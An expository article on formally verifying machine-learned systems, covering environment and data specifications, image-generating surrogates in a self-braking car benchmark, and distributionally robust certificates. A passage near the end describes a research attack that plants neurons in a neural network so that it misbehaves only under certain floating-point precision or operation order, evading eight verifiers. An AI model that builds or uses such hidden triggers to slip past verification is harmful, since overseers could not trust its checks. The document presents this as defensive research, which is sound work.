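# Modeling the environment and unseen data when verifying learned systems

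## What a proof about a learned system must assume

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Unlike a test, which tries one input at a time, a proof covers every input or possible run in some large domain, including those nobody would have thought to try. When the property does not hold, the verification tool usually returns a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the property, which engineers use to repair the design. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon apply such methods to their hardware or software.

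Machine-learned systems are a newer target for verification, and their behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A proof that such a system is safe, robust or fair holds only under assumptions about the environment where it will work and the data it will meet there. If those assumptions are false, the proof is still mathematically correct, but we can conclude little from it about the real system. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the Columbia University computer scientist Jeannette Wing made the assumptions about data an explicit part of the verification problem. She also asked how anyone could specify them and why anyone should trust the result.

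### The system and its surroundings

Wing starts from the standard claim of formal verification:

M ⊨ P

In M ⊨ P, M is the system, either a program or an abstract model of one, P is a precisely stated requirement called a property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In one of her examples, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other, and P is the requirement that the program never deadlocks, meaning that its parts never get stuck waiting for each other.

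For many systems the claim means little until somebody describes what surrounds them. Verifiers then add an environment model E, a formal description of everything outside the system that can affect it:

E, M ⊨ P

If M is a device driver, the program an operating system uses to run a device such as a printer or disk, then E is a model of the operating system. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes building such a model at Microsoft. The main interface between Windows and its drivers had over 800 functions. The team wrote a rough model of the Windows kernel in C and later had to rewrite it, because their tool kept getting stuck on error paths that could not occur. It helped that the team had the Windows source code and colleagues who had written it, and that the interface was so widely used that one set of rules worked for many drivers. The tool later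 checked the drivers that ship with Windows, though Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* documentation now lists it as unsupported.

A car that brakes by itself is a harder case. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes one in which a camera films the road and a neural network classifies the images to detect obstacles. A controller decides whether to brake based on the network's output, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. Braking changes the car's position, which changes what the camera films next, so the system is a closed loop. The property P is that the car always stays more than 5 meters from an obstacle ahead. M is the car, and E has to cover the traffic, roads, pedestrians, buildings "and so on" that Wing lists for a self-driving car. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what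 "and so on" includes.

### Data as part of the claim

Wing then moves from the car to the network inside it. M now stands for the learned model alone, and P for a property of that model, such as robustness (a small change in the input should not change the output) or fairness. Such properties often involve real numbers and probabilities, where a traditional P is a plain true-or-false condition in discrete logic. What she considers perhaps the more significant change is the role of data, and she writes the verification problem as:

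D, M ⊨ P

D is the data specification, a formal statement of which inputs, or which distributions of inputs, the proof covers. Wing divides the data into available data, which developers use to train and test M, and unseen data, on which M will have to work later. More available data tends to make a model more accurate, but Wing asks whether it also makes the model fairer or more robust. Unseen data poses the harder problem, because developers build M to handle it but do not have it. She suggests specifying D as a probability distribution or as a random process that generates the inputs. The mean and variance are enough to specify a normal distribution, for example. She leaves open how to specify large real-world datasets that fit no standard statistical form.

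In the article, E describes the surroundings of a whole system, and D describes the inputs of a learned component. For the braking car, E includes a pedestrian who steps off the curb at dusk, and D includes the resulting images. A complete description of the surroundings, the car's motion and the camera would in principle determine the distribution of images. The surroundings can't be recovered from that distribution, because it leaves out how the pedestrian reacts when the car slows down. D also depends partly on the system under study, because a car that brakes earlier will film different scenes.

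A proof about the network also does not establish that the car behaves correctly. Wing asks how a result about a component "lifts" to the system and leaves the question open. Dreossi and colleagues offer a partial answer. They analyze the car once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Where the car keeps its distance in both cases, the network's answers make no difference. Where it fails even with the perfect classifier, something other than the network is at fault. The network's answers decide the outcome only in the remaining region, so only images from that region need close study. Their method searches for failures and does not prove that there are none. They write that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for systems this complex.

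Wing used this formulation in a preprint, *Trustworthy AI* (2020), and was still teaching it five years later, according to student notes on her lecture *Trustworthy AI* (2025).

Tests of production cars give some idea of what can go wrong when D is narrow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety organization, normally dresses its pedestrian dummies in black shirts and blue pants. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), it changed the clothes and drove three 2023 models at the dummy at 25 mph in the dark. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' outfits, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down under any of three levels of street lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial. The Honda had earlier earned the institute's "advanced" rating for night-time performance.

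The American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) tested four newer cars. At night, with pedestrians in ordinary clothing, the cars avoided 60% of collisions, compared with none in the association's 2019 test. With high-visibility clothing at night, results ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Neither this evaluation nor the IIHS test involved a proof, and IIHS does not know why two of its three cars failed with the reflective strips. But a proof whose D contained only pedestrians in black shirts and blue pants would not have covered a road worker in high-visibility clothing.

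### One distribution, many, or every input

A traditional property begins with "for all", as in "for all values of x, the program returns a positive number" or "for all runs x, the system does not deadlock". Wing asks what should follow those words when M is a learned model. Her October keynote, also titled *Trustworthy AI* (2024), arranges the options as a ladder. Here x ∼ D means the input x comes from the distribution D, and C is a class of distributions that the verifier must specify.

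| Range of the proof | In symbols | What it would mean for the braking network |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | x ∼ D | It detects obstacles at the required rate on one specified mix of roads, weather and people |
| Every distribution in a class | x ∼ D, for all D in C | It does so on every mix in the class, for example with more night driving or different clothing |
| Every distribution | x ∼ D, for all D | It does so on any mix of images whatsoever |
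| Every input | for all x | It is right about each single image the camera could output |

The bottom row is infeasible for camera images. Dreossi and colleagues point out that an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, with three color values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can take 256^(1000×600×3) forms. That number has more than four million digits. Nearly all of those images are colored static, for which there is no correct output.

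Requiring the property to hold for every distribution hardly helps. A distribution may put all its weight on a single image, so one image that the network misreads is enough to refute the claim. Wing rejects this option for a different reason, which is that a model is meant to work only for distributions that real-world phenomena produce. The bottom half of the ladder is therefore too strict, while the top row is too weak because a proof for a single distribution does not cover future data. The remaining option is the class C, which still has to be specified.

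Wing's fairness example shows why a proof must specify which data it covers. Statistical parity, one common definition of fairness, requires that two groups receive favorable decisions at the same rate. A verifier can check this on one dataset, such as the COMPAS data on repeat offending that Wing's keynote cites. But a recruiting tool trained on one population of applicants should ideally be fair on future populations too. No tool can have parity on every conceivable population unless it gives everybody the same answer. If it accepts some applicants and rejects others, one can construct a population in which it accepts everybody in one group and rejects everybody in the other. Wing therefore asks for fairness on the given dataset and on all unseen datasets that are "similar" to it, which requires a formal definition of similarity, such as a distance between distributions.

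For robustness, a common and easily stated choice is to allow every norm-bounded perturbation, meaning every altered image x′ whose distance from the original x is at most some small number ε. Wing finds robustness to "semantic" changes, such as rotating or darkening the picture, more interesting because these correspond to things that happen. A pedestrian who puts on a reflective jacket changes many pixels by a large amount, so a proof for small ε does not cover that case. Which changes belong in C also depends on the task. A dent in a car door should not affect the output of a network that looks for cars on the road, but a network that inspects finished cars in a factory needs to detect it.

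### Why trust the data specification?

Specifying D or C means making assumptions about data that nobody has seen, and Wing notes that this risks becoming circular. M's developers already made assumptions about future data when they chose what to train it on. If they write the same assumptions into D, they are checking M against the beliefs they used to build it. Suppose the developers of the braking network trained it on film in which no pedestrian wore reflective strips, then fitted D to that film. A valid proof might show that the network satisfies P for this D, but it could not reveal the omission, because the strips would be missing from both the training data and the specification.

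Wing compares this with ordinary verification, in which engineers also have to assume that E and P are correct, and revise them when they find a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's engineers could check their model of the Windows kernel against its source code, while a model of next year's pedestrians has nothing equivalent to be checked against.

She proposes two ways to avoid this circularity. One is to check D by a separate method, with tools that statisticians use to criticize their models. Predictive checking, for example, generates artificial data from the model and compares it with real observations. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a conclusion changes when an assumption changes, and residual analysis looks for patterns in the errors. These tools can show that D describes the data at hand poorly. They avoid the circularity only to the extent that the data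 they use did not shape M and D. D would have passed a check against the developers' own film.

The other option is to begin with a specification small or simple enough for a person to inspect, then refine it step by step. For the car, the first specification might cover one adult crossing a straight, dry road at a right angle in daylight. Wing takes the idea from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the kind of procedure the driver tool uses. Ball and colleagues replaced the driver with a much simpler program, searched that program for an error, and checked whether the error could occur in the real driver. If it could not, they added enough detail to rule it out and searched again. For learned models, Wing expects that refinement may lead to changes in D, M or P.

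The simplified driver had all the behaviors of the real one plus some impossible ones, so refinement only had to remove behaviors. A short data specification, however, may leave out cases that do occur, and a search that stays inside the specification will never find them. Those cases have to come from people who know the road or from fresh data. Wing does not discuss this difference, and she presents both proposals as research directions without working through an example of either.

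### Surroundings that resist description

Environment models raise separate problems. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that verification worked so well for device drivers and for cache coherence protocols, the rules that keep several copies of the same memory consistent, because the interface between the system and its environment is well defined. Engineers did not need to know what the environment would do, because they could let it do anything within stated limits. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning it includes every behavior that can occur and possibly some that cannot. The extra behaviors only make the property being verified harder to satisfy, so a proof that holds for the model also holds for the real environment.

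Over-approximating the environment works poorly for city traffic, where behavior is so uncertain that the model has to allow nearly everything. If pedestrians in the model may move in any way at all, one can jump in front of the car too late for braking to help, and the verifier will report a crash. Seshia and colleagues expect so many spurious reports of this sort that verification becomes useless in practice. A probabilistic model can treat such jumps as rare, but then someone has to justify the probabilities.

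Unknown variables are a deeper problem, because an over-approximation can only cover quantities that its designers thought of. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can define all the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic. For example, an engineer may let a pedestrian's position, speed and direction vary without limit and still have no variable for reflective strips.

The environment also includes people, such as the driver of a partly automated car. Researchers have modeled human behavior as an unconstrained or random process, and have also tried to learn it from data, for instance by inferring a driver's goals from the driver's actions. A learned model's accuracy depends on the features its designer chose and on the amount and quality of the data. Wing's circle therefore reappears inside E, because part of the environment model is itself a learned model whose behavior on unseen data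 is in question. Seshia and colleagues suggest that verifiers look for assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee P and that the system can monitor while it runs.

### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the role of assumptions into one formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

On the left, m is the model of the system, x is the material used to design or verify it, such as training data (not a single input), and Ĝ is the guarantee that someone has proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is the environment in which it operates, and G is the guarantee that people care about. A is the assumption that connects the two sides, and u stands for (w, e, m, x). If the proof is sound and the assumption holds, the guarantee carries over to the real world. If the assumption fails, the proof no longer gives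 a reason to believe that the real car is safe, although it may be.

Li and colleagues require that an assumption could be true but could also be shown false, which excludes remarks like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". Their example is the assumption of no distribution shift, which means that the data the real system receives in operation follows the same distribution as the data its developers used. Statistical tests can show that this assumption is false.

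Even a true A does not help if Ĝ was the wrong thing to prove. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which deals with software written by AI agents, separates the two kinds of failure. In its example, the written requirements for a storage program omit the need to store the values clients supply, which is a gap in P. The benchmark generates only predictable values, which is a gap in E. A more realistic benchmark would narrow the gap in E but would not add the missing requirement to P.

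Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a car or robot. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labeled each assumption with one or more subjects. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the modeling of the system itself. External constraints made up 19.0%, but that category includes simulators and other fixed tools. Only 7.1% of all labels concerned the environment and the other agents in it. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%.

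They also tried to write every assumption in formal notation, and counted how often they needed each kind of formal language. Probability, distributions and statistics accounted for 14.1% of 2,299 instances. More often the papers expressed uncertainty as a fixed worst-case bound, from which a reader cannot tell how likely a failure is.

Safety was the most common guarantee, but assumptions about perception supported it less often than they supported claims about performance or feasibility. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare under every guarantee, and most papers treated a network as just another smooth function. These figures call for some caution because the labeling was manual and the broad category for system abstraction may have included assumptions about perception. The choice of papers also probably favored modeling and verification over perception, and page limits may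 partly explain why some assumptions went unstated. Li and colleagues still ask researchers to state what their guarantees require of the sensors and the perception software, including limits on noise and delay and a minimum detection rate for the objects that matter most to safety. Anyone proving a guarantee about the braking car would then have to specify how often its network must recognize a pedestrian, and in what kinds of clothing.

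## Writing the environment down as an explicit model

Any proof about a system in the world relies on some model of its surroundings, even if nobody has written that model down. Seshia and colleagues observe that machine-learning projects usually specify their environment implicitly, through data, and argue that verifiers should turn those assumptions into an explicit model that other people can read, dispute and correct. For example, anyone can see that a model listing the sun's altitude as 0 to 90 degrees leaves out the night, but few people would notice the same omission in a folder of 13,000 images.

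An explicit model also makes counterexamples easier to use. When a verifier reports that the car crashes from 20 meters away at 18 m/s under a low sun, engineers can try that case on a test track. The model also helps when the world changes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. It recommends that developers state important assumptions, monitor them, and track versions as they do with code.

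*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues including Seshia and Wing, is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

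### Combining chance with the worst case

A purely worst-case model fails in traffic because it has to allow situations in which no car could stop in time. The car in the braking benchmark described below slows by at most 7.93 m/s every second, so it needs about 25 meters to stop from 20 m/s. If the model allows another vehicle to pull out and stop 15 meters ahead, no controller can prevent a collision at that speed.

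Seshia and colleagues suggest using probabilities wherever someone can estimate them reliably, and worst-case reasoning for the rest. A Markov decision process combines the two. It consists of states, a set of possible choices in each state, and, for every choice, a probability distribution over the next state. When the car's controller is fixed, the choices belong to the environment. Let p(s) be the highest probability of a crash starting from state s, with p(s) = 1 if s is itself a crash. In every other state,

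p(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where a is a choice the model leaves open, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose a pedestrian at the curb steps out with probability 0.001 and then walks at any speed up to 2 m/s, and the car stops in time only if the speed is below 1.5 m/s. With a worst-case model, the verifier can conclude only that a crash is possible. With the decision process, it computes a crash probability of 0.001, because it picks the worst walking speed but keeps the probability of stepping out at 0.001. If the engineers know only that the probability of stepping out lies between 0.0005 and 0.002, they can use a convex Markov decision process, which lets the verifier also pick the worst value in that range and gives a crash probability of 0.002.

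For richer scenes, Seshia and colleagues prefer probabilistic programs, which draw some of their values at random. Their group's language, Scenic, describes traffic scenes this way, and industrial projects in driving and aerospace have used it. A modeler would have to think of pedestrians in reflective clothing to include them, but could then add them in a few lines.

Computing probabilities is harder when a neural network is part of the system, because nobody can calculate the exact distribution of its outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability of safe behavior from both sides instead. The user supplies a normal distribution for the inputs. The method cuts the input space into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, that all its points are safe or that all are unsafe. The probability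 of landing in a box is easy to compute for a normal distribution, so

Σ P(safe boxes) ≤ P(safe) ≤ 1 − Σ P(unsafe boxes)

The method then splits the undecided box with the highest probability and repeats until little remains undecided. For one network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, the method bounded the probability of meeting the requirement between 0.9847 and 1.0000 in 47 seconds. For another network the upper bound was 0.972, so that network violates the requirement at least 2.8% of the time if the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

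These networks have only five inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a network that takes even a 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image has 1,024 of them. Cameras therefore need a different approach, in which a few numbers describe the whole image.

### A generator in place of the camera

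Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, explain why cameras are hard to model. One would like to prove that the perception network gives the right answer on every image of a car 5 meters ahead, but nobody can define that set of images mathematically. Following earlier work on taxiing aircraft, they replace the camera during verification with a perception surrogate, the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator turns a distance and a few random numbers into an image. The set of images it can produce for 5 meters is precisely defined, so a verifier can work with it. Since the generator is also a neural network, the verifier can join it to the perception network and the controller and analyze all of them as one network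 with a handful of inputs.

However, the random numbers have no clear physical meaning. The grayscale GAN for the braking benchmark takes four of them, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can say which kinds of light or weather that range covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore train a surrogate whose extra inputs are physical quantities. They call it a world model, though it only renders images and is far narrower than the world model Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Each quantity varies over an interval, and the intervals together form a box of physical conditions. In the color version of the benchmark, the only such quantity is the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°, so it is clear that a proof for this box does not cover night or rain.

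The state of the car consists of its distance d from a stationary obstacle, in meters, and its speed v, in meters per second. Every 0.05 seconds the state changes as follows:

d′ = d − 0.05 · v

v′ = v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · b)

Here b is the braking command, between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). The surrogate renders an image from the state and the sun's altitude. The perception network estimates the distance from that image, and the controller chooses b from the estimate and the true speed. The new state determines the next image, which closes the loop.

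The verifier lets the sun's altitude take any value in the box at every step, so in the model the sun can jump from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. This is a traditional over-approximation. It works here because a change of light causes a crash only if it makes the network's output wrong, whereas a vehicle that can appear anywhere can cause a crash whatever the network does.

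### The braking benchmark

The car starts up to 60 meters from the obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and it has to stop before reaching it. Akinwande and colleagues divide these starting states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 meters and 0.3 m/s, and apply a series of analyses to every cell:

1. Falsification looks for crashes by simulating thousands of random starting states and conditions. One confirmed crash is enough to mark the whole cell as unsafe.
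2. Forward analysis computes, step by step, bounds on every state the car could reach from the cell. The cell is safe if the car must have stopped before the lower bound on its distance reaches zero. Where the bounds are too loose, the procedure tightens them or splits the cell into smaller pieces.
3. Symbolic analysis treats several time steps as one large network. This keeps track of how the steps depend on each other, which forward analysis forgets.
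4. Backward analysis starts from the crash and computes which earlier states could lead to it. If the states from the forward analysis include none of these, the cell is safe.

Cai and colleagues had left more than 38% of the cells undecided on the grayscale version. The new procedure used the same GAN and decided all of them.

| Surrogate and method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
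|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN, earlier method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN, new procedure | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color world model, new procedure | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis proved 3,774 grayscale cells safe, forward analysis 2,208, and tighter bounds or smaller pieces another 551. Symbolic analysis added three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helped so little. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

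A third of the cells contain a crash, but roughly nine in ten of those would contain one even if another controller replaced the network. At full braking the car needs v²/15.86 meters to stop, and the starting states that leave it less room than that fill about 31.5% of the grid.

Verification of the color version is incomplete. The procedure has decided over 80% of the cells and has not yet analyzed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a full verification would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The original perception network uses attention, which verifiers can bound only loosely, so they trained a simpler convolutional network for the main result. In a separate comparison with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network, which is larger,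 estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 meters against 0.38 for the convolutional network.

### How faithful is the surrogate?

All these guarantees apply to the surrogate. Cai and colleagues concede that safety with a GAN in the loop does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They instead measure the resemblance with a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical pictures, on images kept out of training. The grayscale GAN scored 0.449 and a grayscale world model scored 0.713. In color, thescores were 0.489 for the GAN and 0.823 for the world model. The color world model has about 29,000 parameters, and the color GAN has 3.86 million.

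This comparison somewhat favors the new model, because it was given the sun's actual altitude for each test image while the GANs were given a neutral setting. The benchmark's one complete result also depends on the grayscale GAN, the least faithful of these surrogates.

A good average score is weak evidence for a safety proof, since a single misleading image at the wrong moment can cause a crash. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a world model has to be faithful enough for the decisions that depend on it, and that prediction error alone does not show whether it is. For the braking car, the useful test is whether the perception network estimates the same distance from a generated image as from a real one. Akinwande and colleagues plot this comparison, but only for the median and the middle half of the estimates, whereas a proof about every possible image depends on the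 extremes.

Another limitation is that the "real" images come from one town in the driving simulator CARLA, so even a perfect score would show only that the surrogate matches the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step. Researchers could then check the surrogate on new camera footage, much as others validate interval models of perception errors on new data.

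This problem affects counterexamples less than proofs. A test drive will reveal in an afternoon that a crash produced by the surrogate could not happen on the road. But if the surrogate leaves out an image that would cause a crash, the proof still succeeds, and nobody has a reason to look for the missing image.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, raised the general form of this objection in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modeling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark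 and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans, which would require a model of human biology far beyond any that exists.

Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered a similar criticism in the comments on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main reply was that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. He added that physics and the engineering disciplines already have formal models backed by extensive experiments. He wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for instance with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak signals. He also expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make proofs of safety easy to produce.

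Other commenters were not convinced. One accepted that a programmer can prove what a program itself will do, but asked how anyone could prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would have to include a model of that server, and of everything else the program might affect. Another argued that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations fitted to measurements for one purpose, and build in wide margins against effects they can't model.

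Omohundro was right about theorem proving, and AI systems have since passed the level he predicted. But making proofs easier to produce does not make a model more accurate. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* concludes that nobody can certify a model of an open, changing world as complete, and predicts that faithful testing will become one of the main bottlenecks as software gets easier to write.

His advice to design for verification suits the braking car's motion better than its camera. Two short equations describe the motion, and engineers can measure the constants on a track, but no such equations describe the images. A designer could try to replace the camera with a sensor that is easier to model, but Seshia and colleagues count lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as hard to model too.

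Hatfield-Dodds is right that an explicit model moves the problem, but the remaining question is narrower. It is whether the surrogate's images match the camera's for every sun altitude between 0° and 90°, rather than whether the car is safe. Researchers can collect evidence on this, although nobody has yet done so with a real camera for this benchmark.

### The computer is part of the environment

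Even a perfect model of the road would omit the arithmetic of the car's computer. Most verifiers analyze a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so results depend on the precision and the order of operations. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

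Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added a few neurons to a network that recognizes handwritten digits so that sums like this one would trigger hidden misbehavior. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version's behavior depended on the order of additions. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

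They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All eight missed the misbehavior that depended on precision and the hardest of the order-dependent versions. These were deliberate backdoors, and a network without one is unlikely to fail so completely. But Szász and colleagues also cite work in which changing the order of operations was enough to create inputs that a network misclassifies. They conclude that verifiers have to treat the computing environment as part of the verification problem.

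The proofs in this section share this weakness. Akinwande and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues both rely on the CROWN family of methods, and two of the eight verifiers belonged to that family. Akinwande and colleagues state that they do not claim soundness against floating-point errors in the library that computes their bounds. The family is also the strongest available. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that its current tool, α,β-CROWN, took first place. The competition checks counterexamples in a single computing environment, the program onnxruntime, and a network might behave differently in another.

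According to Szász and colleagues, a standard method gives valid bounds if the deployed computer always performs the same operations in a known order and the method follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. Graphics processors often change the order from one run to the next, and forcing them to keep it fixed slows them down. *TAO* (2025) deals with such variation in a related task, checking whether somebody else ran a network correctly. It allows each operation a margin of error, derived partly from the floating-point standard and partly from measurements on real hardware.

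## Proving the property for every distribution close to the available data

An environment model can omit reflective clothing because nobody thought of it. Distributionally robust guarantees avoid this problem by not modeling the environment. The verifier states only how far the deployment data may drift from the available data, then proves a bound that holds for every distribution within that distance. If the bound allows for 2% of inputs being of some new kind, it holds whether those inputs contain reflective strips, fog or a type of scooter that doesn't exist yet. This approach requires no simulator or trained surrogate, and the only information some versions need about the network is its error rate on test data.

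### The worst case over an uncertainty set

Let P be the distribution of the available data and h the learned model. A loss ℓ measures how bad the output h(x) is when the right answer is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. The uncertainty set U is the set of distributions over which the verifier claims a guarantee, usually

U = {Q : dist(P, Q) ≤ ρ}

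where ρ is called the radius. The quantity to bound is the worst-case expected loss over that set:

R(U) = sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here E_Q is the average over Q, and "sup" is the smallest number that this average does not exceed for any Q in U. U serves as the class C in Wing's ladder and formally defines "similar" data. How much U covers depends on the choice of distance.

### A certificate that needs only the error rate

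Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance. If P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of an outcome z, then

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))² )

To compute the distance between two distributions, we take the square root of each outcome's probability under both, square the difference between the two roots, and add up these squares over all outcomes. The distance is the square root of half that sum. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

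Their theorem applies to any loss between 0 and some maximum M. If the loss has mean μ and variance V on P, then every Q within distance ρ satisfies

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √V + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · (M − μ − V/(M − μ))

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + (M − μ)²/V). For a classifier with error rate p, we have M = 1, μ = p and V = p(1 − p), and the bound reduces to

error on Q ≤ sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − ρ²)), for ρ² ≤ 1 − √p

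The sines appear because the proof treats each distribution as a vector of length 1 whose components are the square roots of the probabilities. The angle between the vectors for P and Q is arccos(1 − H²). A distribution's error rate is the squared sine of the angle between its vector and the nearest vector for an error-free distribution. That angle is arcsin √p for the available data, and a shift of size ρ can increase it by at most arccos(1 − ρ²).

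Suppose the braking network misreads 5% of its images. For ρ = 0.1, the two angles are 0.226 and 0.142, and the squared sine of their sum is 0.129. The network therefore misreads at most 12.9% of images from any distribution within that distance. For ρ = 0.3, the bound is 36.9%. These figures omit the finite-sample correction that Weber and colleagues include in their experiments because a test set gives only an estimate of p. Their certificates hold with 99% probability.

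Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, object that the theorem is valid only below a threshold distance and so applies only to small shifts. For error rates, the threshold does not weaken the guarantee. With p = 5%, the threshold is about ρ = 0.88, where the bound reaches 100%. A distribution made up entirely of images that the network misreads is exactly that far from P, so no method could guarantee an error rate below 100% beyond that distance.

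The theorem treats the model as a black box, so it can be applied to large models. In 2022, Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet's thousand classes, and for the language model BERT on Yelp reviews. The largest dataset used with the earlier methods they list was MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

### What the radius means

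One way to interpret a radius of 0.1 is to suppose that a share s of the deployment inputs is of a kind absent from training and that the rest still follow P. The Hellinger distance is then √(1 − √(1 − s)). In the worst case, the network is wrong on every new input and still wrong on 5% of the familiar ones.

| Share of new inputs | Hellinger distance | Highest possible error for this mix | Certified bound |
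|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| 17% | 0.30 | 21% | 37% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 33.5% | 52% |

The certified bound is higher because it covers every distribution at the same distance, including some with no new inputs. If dusk and rain become more common, for example, the images the network already misreads may make up 12.9% of the total instead of 5%. That distribution is also 0.1 away from P.

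When the network makes no mistakes on the available data, there are none to multiply, so the bound equals s. Weber and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They colored the digits 0–4 green and 5–9 red, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then mixed in digits with the colors swapped. The classifier had learned to rely on color, so it was right on the original digits and wrong on the swapped ones. The certificates were quite tight.

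A low average error rate can hide serious failures. If 2% of pedestrians wear reflective strips and the network misses every one of them, its error rate may be only 6.9%, well within the certified 12.9%. The guarantee holds, but it does not protect road workers. To protect them, someone has to specify a separate requirement for people in high-visibility clothing, which still means anticipating that the clothing matters.

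### Distances that still work when the data do not overlap

A new camera with a slightly warmer tint might produce no image that the old one could have produced. The Hellinger distance is then 1, however faint the tint, and the certificate is empty. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance. It treats probability as a mass that one can move, and measures how far the mass has to travel, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

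W₁(P, Q) = inf E‖x − x′‖

where x follows P, x′ follows Q, and the infimum ("inf") picks the cheapest way of pairing them up. A faint tint moves every image a short way, so the distance is small.

To use this distance, the verifier needs to know how quickly the model's loss can change as an input moves. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the basic certificate:

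E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + ρ · L

L is a Lipschitz bound, so the loss never changes by more than L times the distance an input moves. L can be extremely large for deep networks. If the loss cannot exceed 1 and L is 100, a radius of 0.01 makes the certificate useless. The certificate also holds only if the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same.

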